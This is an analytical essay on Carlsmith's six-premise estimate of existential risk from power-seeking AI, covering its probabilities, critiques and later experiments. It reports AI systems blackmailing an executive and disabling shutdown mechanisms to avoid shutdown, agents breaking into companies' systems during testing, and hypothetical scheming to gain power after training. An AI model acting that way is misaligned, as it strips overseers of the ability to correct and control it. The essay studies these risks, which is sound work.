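# Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of existential risk from power-seeking AI: takeoff speed and the bias of multiplied probabilities

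## The report, its six premises and the terms it uses

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, estimates the chance that humanity loses control of advanced AI systems and that those systems permanently take power from people. Carlsmith, a researcher with a background in philosophy, wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI among other causes. He split the argument for worry into six premises, gave each one a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5% by 2070.

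Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) had already set out versions of this worry. Carlsmith's report was unusual because it laid out the whole argument as a list of claims and gave a probability for each. In *Superintelligence*, for instance, Bostrom put no probabilities on the steps of his argument, so a reader cannot tell how likely he thought the bad outcome was.

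Carlsmith (2021) posted *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 28 April 2021 and asked for comments. The work was part of Open Philanthropy's "Worldview Investigations" project, but he explained that the views were his own rough ones, not the foundation's. In a reply under the post, he described the modest aim of clarifying an argument that many people already believed and were spending a lot of money and effort on. He wanted to state it so that readers could say which step they rejected and by how much, which a phrase like "significant risk" doesn't allow.

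A version of the report appeared on the preprint server arXiv in 2022, with a note that Carlsmith's estimate had risen to above 10%. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2023) announced an edition less than half as long for *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection from Oxford University Press. The six premises and their 2021 probabilities remain the usual point of reference.

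Carlsmith leaves out people who use AI to seize power for themselves and AI accidents in which no system seeks power. He picked 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true. Most of the argument would also work with a later date, which would raise his estimate.

### The terms

Carlsmith takes the term *existential catastrophe* from Ord, who defined it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith loosely defines it as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilization could realistically reach. Human extinction would normally qualify. It might also qualify if people survived but permanently lost all say over what happens, and the claim that it would is the last of Carlsmith's six premises.

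The systems he worries about have three properties. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world when someone does them very well. Scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and military, business or political strategy are his examples. It need not be good at everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together.
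- **Agentic planning.** The system makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Carlsmith doesn't require any particular inner machinery. It is enough that people can predict the system's behavior by supposing that it plans. By this test AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, is a planner and a thermostat isn't. Nor is a text generator that writes out a business plan on request, unless it chooses its words in order to promote some objective of its own.
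- **Strategic awareness.** The model behind those plans is broad and accurate enough to capture what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the physical world. Such a system could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off, about as well as a human could. AlphaGo fails here, because its model covers nothing beyond the board.

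Carlsmith deliberately set the capability threshold below "superintelligence" or "human-level AI". He was looking for the properties a system needs in order to be dangerous, and he accepted that some systems with all three would pose little threat. The low threshold makes the first premise more likely to be true, but it should also make readers less sure that the later premises follow.

Carlsmith calls an AI system's behavior *misaligned* when its designers did not intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A misaligned AI resembles an employee who cleverly steals from the company, rather than one who gives a bad presentation through lack of skill. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a stock is incompetent, not misaligned, as long as its objective was to make money.

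Plenty of misaligned behavior is harmless to civilization as a whole. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town suffer, but the harm stops there. The AI would be engaged in *misaligned power-seeking* if it hacked into extra computers to help it route the electricity, or resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid. The term means active effort to gain or keep power in ways the designers did not intend, because of problems with the system's objectives.

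Carlsmith defines two standards of safety. A system is *fully PS-aligned* (PS for power-seeking) if it would not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of our universe. It is *practically PS-aligned* if it does not do so on any input it will in fact receive. "Input" here means information that arrives through the channels the designers meant the system to use. Rewriting the system's internals doesn't count, just as a soldier isn't disloyal because brain surgery could change his allegiance. The practical standard is much easier to meet, because a system that would grab power in some strange situation still passes if that situation never arises. Practical PS-alignment therefore depends on the system's circumstances as well as the system itself. Carlsmith uses the practical standard in his premises because whether people are harmed depends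 on what a system actually does.

### Why an AI might seek power

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, such as money, computing capacity and freedom from interference. An agent with almost any objective therefore has some reason to gain power, nearly by definition, and a strategically aware planner can notice this. For example, a system can't pursue its objective once it is switched off, so staying on is useful to it whatever the objective is. This idea is usually called *instrumental convergence*, because agents with different ends converge on similar means. If the objective is a bad one, a capable agent would work against the people trying to stop it, which a crashed plane or nuclear contamination does not do. Carlsmith presents this as an empirical expectation about most such systems and not as a law, since one can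 describe an AI that plans cleverly toward a bad objective but never considers taking power. He also names this step as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

### The premises and their probabilities

Here are the six premises in plain words, with the credence (subjective probability) that Carlsmith gave each in April 2021. Each credence is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

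1. By 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned once deployed than to build ones that would not be, but that still look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways with a large impact, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars: 65%.
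5. Some of this power-seeking grows, taken together, until it has permanently disempowered roughly all of humanity: 40%.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one claim on the assumption that certain others are true. The 40% beside the fifth premise is Carlsmith's probability that AI disempowers humanity, assuming that the technology exists, people badly want it, safe versions are much harder to make than tempting unsafe ones, and misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. It is easy to forget these assumptions and misread the 40% as his overall probability that AI disempowers humanity.

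Conditional probabilities are the right thing to multiply, and a small example shows why. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100 in some town, and the main street floods on 10 days out of 100, always when it rains. What is the chance that tomorrow brings both rain and a flood? It is plainly 10%, because every flood day is a rainy day. Multiplying the two overall rates, 30% by 10%, gives 3%, which is far too low. The mistake was to use the flood rate for all days when the question had already assumed rain. Among rainy days the street floods one time in three, and 30% times one third gives the correct 10%. In symbols, with the upright bar read as "given",

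P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

With more claims the pattern continues, and each new factor assumes everything before it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

This is the *chain rule*, an identity of probability theory that holds whether or not the claims depend on one another. The multiplication is therefore valid, but a person can still put in the wrong numbers. The easiest mistake is to use a number closer to the overall flood rate where the formula requires the rate on rainy days.

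The table below shows the running product of Carlsmith's credences after each premise. The two right-hand columns repeat the calculation with the first five credences each raised by ten percentage points.

| Premise | Credence, 2021 | Product so far | Credence plus ten points | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 67.5% |
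| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 20.8% | 50% | 33.8% |
| 4. Failures above $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% | 75% | 25.3% |
| 5. Disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 50% | 12.7% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% (unchanged) | 12.0% |

The probabilities of the first four premises multiply to 13.5%, so in 2021 Carlsmith's estimates implied roughly a one-in-seven chance that by 2070 misaligned AI systems would do over a trillion dollars of damage by this route. Most of those cases would not end in existential catastrophe, because he thought it more likely than not that humanity would contain the problem even then. A reader who takes the first premise for granted gets about 8% from the other five.

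### How firm the 5% is

Ten points is a small change for guesses of this kind, since few people could explain why they hold a view about the incentives of the 2060s at 80% and not at 90%. But adding ten points to each of five premises raises the total from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to just under 2%, because small shifts in the same direction compound. Such shifts also tend to occur together, since someone more pessimistic than Carlsmith about one premise will often be more pessimistic about several.

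Carlsmith ran a version of this test himself. He reported in the discussion of the draft that the total varied between about 0.1% and about 40% when he put his low-end and high-end guesses into the premises. This 400-fold range doesn't require extreme inputs, since six premises at about 86% each multiply to 40%, and six at about 32% each multiply to 0.1%. His central estimate also varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had most in mind. He took this instability as a reason to put little weight on the exact figure, and added that the possibility of higher risk might be the more worrying side of the instability.

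The wording of the premises adds to the uncertainty, since it is unclear how strong a "strong" incentive is or how much harder "much harder" is. Carlsmith says he has not formulated the premises precisely enough for a prediction market, where someone must eventually rule on whether each claim came true. Two people who disagree about the third premise may be interpreting it differently. This affects the final estimate less than the individual steps, because "humanity permanently disempowered by 2070" is clearer than most of the premises that lead to it.

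Carlsmith also had two broader reasons for a lower estimate, which he tried to allow for, hazily by his own account, when he set the credences. The whole story struck him as a very specific way for the future to go, and specific stories about the future are usually wrong. The people he discussed the subject with most were his friends and colleagues, a group heavily selected for concern about AI. However, a catastrophe of this kind could happen without all six premises being true. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. If one accepts the credences, their product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and he suggested adding a percentage point or two to cover such cases.

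So the 5% is best read as one careful person's view in April 2021, with the reasons laid out so that others can revise them. How much more readers can rely on it depends on two questions about the method.

One concerns *takeoff*, the transition from a lower level of frontier AI capability to a much higher and riskier one. Earlier writers had often assumed that this transition would be very fast. Carlsmith wanted an argument that did not need that assumption, and in a March 2022 lecture, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he said that the danger is still very real without it. But he gave each premise a single probability, and a person's probability that humanity corrects a failure in time may depend heavily on how much time they think there will be. The argument may therefore not be neutral on the speed of takeoff.

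The other is whether a chain of premises pushes the final number down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for reaching a misleadingly small number this way. Carlsmith raised the same concern about his own work in the lecture. He said that a person who is unwilling to be confident about any single premise will get a lower answer with every premise they add, and that the number of premises can be arbitrary.

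## Premises one to three: whether such systems are feasible, wanted and hard to align

Events since 2021 have nearly settled Carlsmith's first premise and largely settled his second. People remain about as divided as before over the third, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that are tempting to deploy.

### Premise 1: APS systems are feasible by 2070 (65%)

The first premise holds if, by 2070, people know how to build an APS system and someone can afford to, even if nobody has built one. Carlsmith names no price, so it is debatable whether a system that only a rich government could pay for would count. He is more definite about capability. The system must be able to take over a task such as engineering or military strategy almost completely, so a program that only helps a skilled engineer doesn't qualify.

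The 2070 date, which is within many readers' lifetimes, also matters to the later premises, because the further off APS systems are, the less anyone can learn about them from today's AI.

Carlsmith spent little time on this premise and relied mostly on other people's forecasts. His colleague Ajeya Cotra built a model that starts from the computing power of the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning. It put the chance of "transformative" AI by 2070 at more than 65%. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had a median date of 2038 for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI). Expert surveys were less helpful. In 2017 the median expert put the chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 at more than 50% or more than 30%, depending on the wording. The same experts gave only a 3% or 10% chance to the full automation of labor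 by that year, although the two questions describe nearly the same thing. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but a figure under 10% seemed weirdly confident to him.

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, thought Carlsmith's 65% was too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he put his own figure above 80%, partly because skeptics could no longer name specific abilities that AI lacked. Fifteen years earlier they had said that AI was far off because it couldn't recognize images or play Go, and now it could do both. Carlsmith replied that impressive progress can hide how much work remains. For example, after more than fifty years of good neuroscience, we may be less than halfway to copying a human brain in software because the brain is so complicated.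 He also doubted that anyone understood AI well enough to recognize a hurdle if there was one.

Much of that doubt has gone. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described how Anthropic's Claude moved a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Carlsmith's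 premise requires much less, since an APS system only has to beat the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power by 2070.

A reader at the end of 2026 therefore has little reason to stay at 65%. Raising that credence to 95% without changing the other five moves Carlsmith's total from about 5% to 7.5%. But the others may need to change too, because they are conditional on APS systems arriving at any time before 2070. One of Carlsmith's reasons for hope about alignment was that fifty years is a long time to make progress, and that reason mostly disappears if the systems arrive in the 2020s. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

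### Premise 2: strong incentives to build them (80%)

The 80% is Carlsmith's probability that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems once they are feasible. These systems must be strategically aware and highly capable as well as agentic. People sometimes misread the figure as the chance that anyone will even try to build agentic AI, which would make it absurd, since plenty of people were already trying in 2021. Carlsmith also uses "incentives" unusually broadly. If people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every buyer would prefer a fireproof one.

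Of the reasons people might build such systems, Carlsmith gives the most weight to their usefulness. Planning with a model of the world is a very general way to get things done, especially in unfamiliar situations that leave little room for trial and error, such as running a scientific experiment, selling a new product or achieving a military goal. Strategic awareness helps too, because a system that doesn't understand who holds power in a company or a war will be bad at pursuing anyone's aims in either. Even a system that only answers questions may do better if it plans which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

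Available techniques might also push developers this way. Many useful jobs offer too little data to train a specialist system from scratch, so the most efficient approach may be to train one system with broad knowledge of the world and adapt it to each job. If that training uses huge amounts of internet text, it will be hard to keep the system ignorant of its own situation. If planning is a good way to predict text, enough training on predicting text may also produce a system that plans without its developers intending it, and they may be unable to tell.

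The remaining 20% comes mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness may be less useful than they seem. Carlsmith distrusted his own sense that a task obviously requires them, because similar claims about what AI would need have often been wrong. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had very little broad understanding of their surroundings, though one might have expected them to need it. Narrow, specialized tools might handle most tasks instead.

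Premise 2 could still be true if the work were split among several programs. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's job with four programs. One proposes plans, one predicts their effect on long-term earnings, one predicts whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical, and one divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together they pursue higher earnings, though none does so alone, and the combination could be an APS system. People could do some of the steps themselves, but Carlsmith expected competition to push them out of the process as the software got faster.

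Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who reviewed the report, accepted the conclusion but not the main reason for it. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he pointed out that a system could in principle learn any useful behavior from enough experience, without planning. A version of AlphaGo that never looked ahead could match the real one if it played enough games. A system that plans needs far less experience, which is why Garfinkel found the argument from available techniques convincing. Carlsmith replied that some tasks offer no such experience, such as working out how to build a car from the materials on a new planet. The dispute makes little difference to the premise, because on either view developers who want capable systems end up with ones that plan.

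Garfinkel was more concerned about what counts as one system. Thousands of people and many pieces of software developed the International Space Station, and an AI replacement for them might also be a loose network of models. If such a network went wrong, the fault might lie in how people had connected its parts, and research on training a single model would be less relevant. Carlsmith agreed that this could matter a lot, but he didn't want readers to conclude that a modular system would have none of the problems he described.

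The commercial agents of 2026 are good evidence for premise 2. *Fortune* reported in December that OpenAI had opened its Dots agents, which browse the web, send email and make purchases for their users, to anyone paying $20 a month. The industry already seems to meet any plausible definition of "strong incentives" to build agents. Some design without strategic awareness could still turn out cheaper or better by the time APS systems are available, but that possibility now seems to justify five or ten percentage points of doubt rather than Carlsmith's twenty. With each of the first two premises at 95% and the rest unchanged, his total would be about 9%.

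### Premise 3: alignment is much harder (40%)

The third premise is that an APS system that is practically PS-aligned will be much harder to build than one that isn't but still looks good enough for someone to want to deploy it. Carlsmith gives this a 40% probability.

Carlsmith's argument that alignment is difficult starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any objective. He argues that if an APS system sometimes plans strategically toward an objective its designers didn't intend, we should expect by default that on some inputs it will also seek power in ways they didn't intend. Bostrom had already listed the likely forms of this: staying in existence, keeping its present objectives, becoming smarter, developing technology and acquiring resources. A small OpenAI experiment illustrates the last of these. The researchers trained AI players at hide-and-seek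 in a simulated environment, and rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for seeing them. Both sides learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock up the ramps before the seekers could use them.

Carlsmith argues that most people don't seek power because getting it usually takes too much effort, so their example needn't count against the idea that AIs would seek it. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, because the likely return isn't worth the effort, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. An AI that could gain power easily would be in much the same position as the person crossing the street.

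If bad objectives lead to power-seeking, developers need to give systems good ones. This is difficult because they usually train a system on a stand-in for what they want, such as a score or a human rating, and a system optimized hard for the stand-in can do well on it without doing what they want. For example, an AI rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course drove its boat in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Another system, trained on human ratings, placed its hand so that it looked to the raters as if it was grasping an object. People can easily fix such faults in weak systems, but this gets harder as systems find solutions that no human would think of, because the raters can no longer follow what they are rating.

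Even a perfect training signal might not give a system the intended objective, because training selects for behavior, and different objectives can produce the same behavior. Suppose every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit. A system that looks for green arrows will score as well as one that looks for exits, but it will go to the wrong place if someone moves the arrow. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people want sex, safety and status, and they use birth control. In a simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, creatures evolved such a strong attraction to trees, where they could hide from predators, that in old age they starved rather than leave them. Carlsmith calls the frequency of such failures an open empirical question, but he sees reasons to expect some. A stand-in objective may be simpler to learn than the intended one. Many different objectives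 would also give a strategically aware system a reason to behave well in training, since good behavior gets it deployed.

But practical PS-alignment doesn't require perfect objectives. Developers can also limit what a system is able to do. A system that is excellent at cancer research but bad at hacking, persuasion and military strategy is much less dangerous, and about as useful for curing cancer. Developers might also give a system only short-term objectives, so that it has less reason to work on schemes that would take years to succeed. They can control its circumstances as well. Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor, Bob, who only wants money for himself. He pays Bob for the work, gives him no access to the company's bank account, and relies on the law to deter theft. This works as long as Bob isn't too good at hacking or avoiding detection. Developers will want to keep making their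 systems more capable, so the controls must improve as fast as the systems do.

AI systems are also harder to test than planes or bridges, because they may behave differently during a test. Carlsmith cites a primitive case. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast the digital organisms in a simulation replicated, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stopped replicating there. When Ofria varied the environment to make it harder to recognize, they evolved to only sometimes do the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them still passed the test.

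### Why the number is only 40%

Despite these difficulties, Carlsmith gave the third premise a probability of only 40%. He expected full PS-alignment, on every physically possible input, to be very difficult. He was much less sure that the practical standard would be so hard to meet, since strong training against visible power-seeking, together with sensible limits on systems' capabilities and circumstances, might help a lot.

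The comparison in premise 3 lowers the estimate further, because alignment could be very hard without the premise being true if the failures were obvious. A household robot that attacks the family cat may be difficult to fix, but it isn't attractive to deploy because nobody will buy it. For the premise to hold, dangerous systems must be fairly easy to build and must also look acceptable. A system could look acceptable by pretending to be safer than it is. Carlsmith regards that as quite a specific behavior, because the system's objectives must concern what happens after deployment, the pretence must serve those objectives, and it must fool people who are looking for it. Alternatively, decision-makers might deploy a system despite visible warning signs because it is very profitable, because a rival would otherwise deploy one first, or because they overestimate their ability to control it.

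In his appendix, Carlsmith gives a shorter version of the argument that leaves out premise 2 and puts the alignment premise at 35%. The full version gives strong incentives an 80% probability, and the alignment premise 40% if those incentives exist. For the two versions to agree, the alignment premise must have a probability of only 15% *without* strong incentives, because 80% × 40% + 20% × 15% = 35%. So he thought weak incentives would make a dangerous system much less tempting to deploy.

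### Doubts about instrumental convergence

Garfinkel found this the least convincing part of the report, and gave premise 3 only 15%. He agreed that for most possible objectives the best plan would involve taking power, but he doubted that an AI with flawed objectives would usually seek power. In one of his examples, trainers penalize a system for anything close to violence and also for walking through a door marked as a fire exit. The training environment has only one such door, so the system learns to avoid that door rather than fire exits in general. Later it misbehaves by walking through other fire exits, but it still refuses to hurt anyone. Garfinkel saw no reason why such cases should be unusual.

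His toy car example makes the same point more sharply. The car can leave its engine off, or turn it on and choose from many speeds. Turning the engine on opens up far more futures, so it is the best move for the vast majority of possible objectives. Yet penalizing the car a few times for turning the engine on will train it to leave the engine off. Adding a thousand finer speed settings increases the incentive to start the engine but doesn't make the training harder.

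In his replies, Carlsmith agreed that it might be better to ask directly whether a system will seek power than to ask first about misalignment in general. He also called the possibility that training removes bad forms of power-seeking one of his main sources of optimism. But he thought Garfinkel focused too much on behavior. Garfinkel had argued that trainers would have to reward a long series of increasingly terrible actions to turn a helpful assistant into a would-be conqueror. Carlsmith was more worried that they would reward *good* behavior from a system that was behaving well in order to gain power later, in which case there might be no terrible actions to penalize. He added that this was a specific story and that he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen.

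Garfinkel also compared exploding pants with crashing planes. It is easy to make pants that explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making pants leads to explosions. A crash is a much more natural kind of failure for a plane. The disagreement about premise 3 is almost entirely about whether an AI that tries to take over is more like the plane or the pants. Carlsmith said that things would be "really looking up" if instrumental convergence turned out to be false.

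The philosopher David Thorstad criticized Carlsmith's argument along similar lines in 2023 and later developed the criticism in a paper. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that power would help many agents reach their goals. A stronger one is that many agents will therefore pursue power. The strongest is that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that Carlsmith needs the strongest claim but mostly supports the weakest. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Misaligned goals can also be harmless, as with an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea.

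Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, model an agent that moves between states of the world and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* roughly as how well the agent can expect to do from there, whatever it turns out to want:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

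Here R(s) is the reward in state s, V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. They then prove that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of reassigning rewards among states.

A small example shows why this makes shutdown unattractive. Suppose an agent must end up in one of three states, "off", A or B, and the rewards 3, 1 and 0 are assigned to them in some order. "Off" gets the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders. With a hundred alternatives to "off", it would have the highest reward about one time in 101.

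Thorstad objects that training is nothing like assigning rewards at random. He would help an old woman across the street, not rob her. Swapping the values he places on these two acts describes a man who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he might easily have been that man. Adding blackmail and murder to the things he could do to her makes no difference, although most reassignments would then favor a crime. He also applies the theorem to a case where the single "off" state is replaced with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. By the same counting, most agents should now want to go there and stay. Either the danger has a very easy fix, or counting options doesn't predict what agents will do.

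This seems right about the theorem, and Garfinkel makes nearly the same point with his car example, without the mathematics. But Carlsmith's informal argument doesn't rest on the theorem. He also doesn't need a claim as broad as Thorstad's strongest one, which covers a wide range of intelligent agents, because premise 4 requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power on a large scale. Thorstad's objection does count against premise 3, because if dangerous objectives are a rare accident of training, safe systems can't be much harder to build than dangerous ones.

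Thorstad's evidence that they would be rare is weaker. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumors to speed up the research. The model's answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. Carlsmith had already explained in 2021 why such an answer is weak evidence. He expected advanced systems to understand very well what people want from them, since that is part of being capable, but he doubted whether they would pursue it for its own sake.

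### How hard is too hard?

Soares attacked the premise from the opposite side. He thought everyone could die even if alignment is not extraordinarily difficult, because it only has to be too difficult to finish between when the first team has a sufficiently capable system and when somebody deploys one. He compared the hope that alignment will be easy to a programmer's hope that new code will have no bugs. He also thought a dangerous system could be deployed without looking very good. If the system drew up plans to kill everyone, he expected its developers to retrain it until the plans stopped showing up in their tests, and then to deploy it.

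Carlsmith expected people to have more time than that. In his replies to Soares, he wrote that by default researchers would have years to work with systems strong enough to teach them about the real problem but too weak to cause a catastrophe. Companies would deploy systems in limited settings, learn what goes wrong and withdraw them if necessary, so he thought it misleading to picture deployment as a single all-or-nothing gamble. He also thought that the head of an AI company who saw a system's plan to kill everyone would do much more than order another round of retraining. Developers will be deliberately trying to shape what their systems care about, whereas evolution had no aim of making people care about their genes. He gave some weight to the possibility that systems will simply do what people train them to do.

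Soares has a good point about the wording of the premise. The outcome depends on whether developers solve the problem in the time they have, and "much harder" is only a rough guide to that. Researchers might overcome a severe difficulty in thirty years, but even a modest one could be fatal if they have only a few months.

### Carlsmith's later view

Carlsmith now considers his treatment of instrumental convergence one of the weakest parts of the report. He argued from misaligned behavior on *some* inputs to power-seeking on *some* inputs, but premise 3 concerns the inputs a system will actually receive. For those inputs, the question is whether seeking power would be worth it to that particular system, which depends on its other goals, its chance of success, how bad failure would be for it and how well it could do by cooperating. He admitted that people arguing about AI risk, himself included,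 had rarely examined such trade-offs in detail. The report discusses options and incentives, as in the example of Bob the contractor, but he describes that part as more a list of challenges than a direct argument for expecting failure.

Carlsmith now thinks the argument depends heavily on how easily a system could take over. If it could do so very easily and in many different ways, something close to the classic argument still works. For weaker systems, he knows of no very clean argument, just a list of concerns that grow as takeover gets easier. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he asked whether a system might behave well in training in order to gain power afterward, and put the chance at roughly 25% for goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to do it, if developers train them with ordinary methods.

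### What experiments have found

Researchers can now test some of this on real models. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 leading models access to email at a fictional company. Each model read that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. Thorstad's question about cancer can't reveal this gap between understanding and pursuit. However, the researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options. When told to consider whether the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

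Other experiments test only whether models resist shutdown. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models disabled the shutdown mechanism, in up to 97% of runs under some conditions, even when told not to interfere with it. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) examined an earlier version of the experiment. The resistance vanished when they told the models plainly that shutdown took priority over the task, so the models in that version were probably confused about which instruction came first.

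Companies had already released most of these models to the public, so it is clearly possible to build a system that seeks power in some situations and is still attractive to deploy. Premise 3 compares the difficulty of building such a system with the difficulty of building one that doesn't seek power, and the experiments provide less evidence about the second. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) described very little behavior of this kind, which suggests that ordinary training can remove much of it. But the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and some of the bad behavior came back when researchers suppressed its internal representation of that idea. In the security incidents of 2026, newer agents still broke into real companies' systems while their developers were testing them.

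## Premises four to six: harmful failures, failed correction and catastrophe

### Premise 4: failures costing more than $1 trillion (65%)

People tend to avoid technology that is obviously unsafe, and manufacturers have financial reasons to be cautious. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. So even if premise 3 is true, Carlsmith still has to explain why anyone would release an APS system that will seek power against its designers' wishes.

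His main answer is that such a system could be extremely useful, and that its developers would have seen this in testing. He imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees much cleverer than people, which live in a laboratory and work for food and entertainment. They can design vaccines, cure cancers and devise winning business and military strategies, but they don't care about helping humans, and in some circumstances they would seize power to get more of what they want. Carlsmith doubts that everyone would leave them in the laboratory. In a pandemic there would be strong pressure to ask them for a vaccine, and a candidate who refused their advice might lose a Senate race to one who took it. As people put the chimpanzees to work in more places, some would find unforeseen opportunities to seize power. The argument doesn't depend on the chimpanzees deceiving anyone.

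Garfinkel was more optimistic than Carlsmith overall, but he told Open Philanthropy that the discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his views more than any other part of the report.

Competition adds to the temptation. Whoever releases a system gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk, as with carbon emissions. One release may add very little danger, so it can make sense for the company even if many such releases together are disastrous. Rivals in a race may also cut back on safety work, which pushes the others to cut theirs. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as inevitable. Drug companies also gain a lot from being first, yet competition hasn't led them to keep cutting safety, perhaps because regulation, liability and market pressure prevent it.

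The number of developers also matters. Suppose twenty developers could each release a dangerous system, and each has a 95% chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty hold back is 36%. Real decisions would be less independent, since the developers would rely on much the same safety methods, but some would still be more reckless or overconfident than others. Carlsmith adds that developers who spend less on safety can spend more on capability, so the least careful developers might end up with the most powerful systems.

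Deception would make all of this worse, since a system may behave well only to be released. Carlsmith expects developers to catch crude lies in early systems, as parents catch their children's. Systems much smarter than their developers would be harder to catch, and a system that can deceive its developers has a reason to let them believe they have solved the problem of deception.

A system might also escape before anyone decides to release it. In a mild version of this in 2026, agents being tested broke into real companies' systems.

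Premise 4 requires such failures to do more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. This is a total across all systems and incidents, so no single disaster has to be that large. For comparison, Carlsmith cites about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, $770 billion for the Chernobyl accident and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States.

Garfinkel found a trillion dollars of damage hard to picture. It might mean ruined factories, a financial crash, a pandemic or a bad policy that slows economic growth, and some of these would take much more frightening AI systems than others. He would rather have skipped the premise and estimated the chance of disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the threshold was somewhat ambiguous, and noted that it would miss a case in which AI systems built their own economy and outgrew human institutions without damaging anything.

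Carlsmith's 65% is this high because it assumes the first three premises. If they hold, people are probably already building systems that would seek power and that somebody badly wants to use. He expects less responsible developers to take the risk and others to feel pressure to follow, and he is pessimistic about international agreement.

He gives three main reasons for the remaining 35%. People will probably have seen quite a few smaller failures by then, so the premise requires that they responded badly to them. The systems may have limited abilities or only short-term objectives, which would reduce the damage. Finally, markets, regulators and self-interest all push people to avoid mistakes on this scale.

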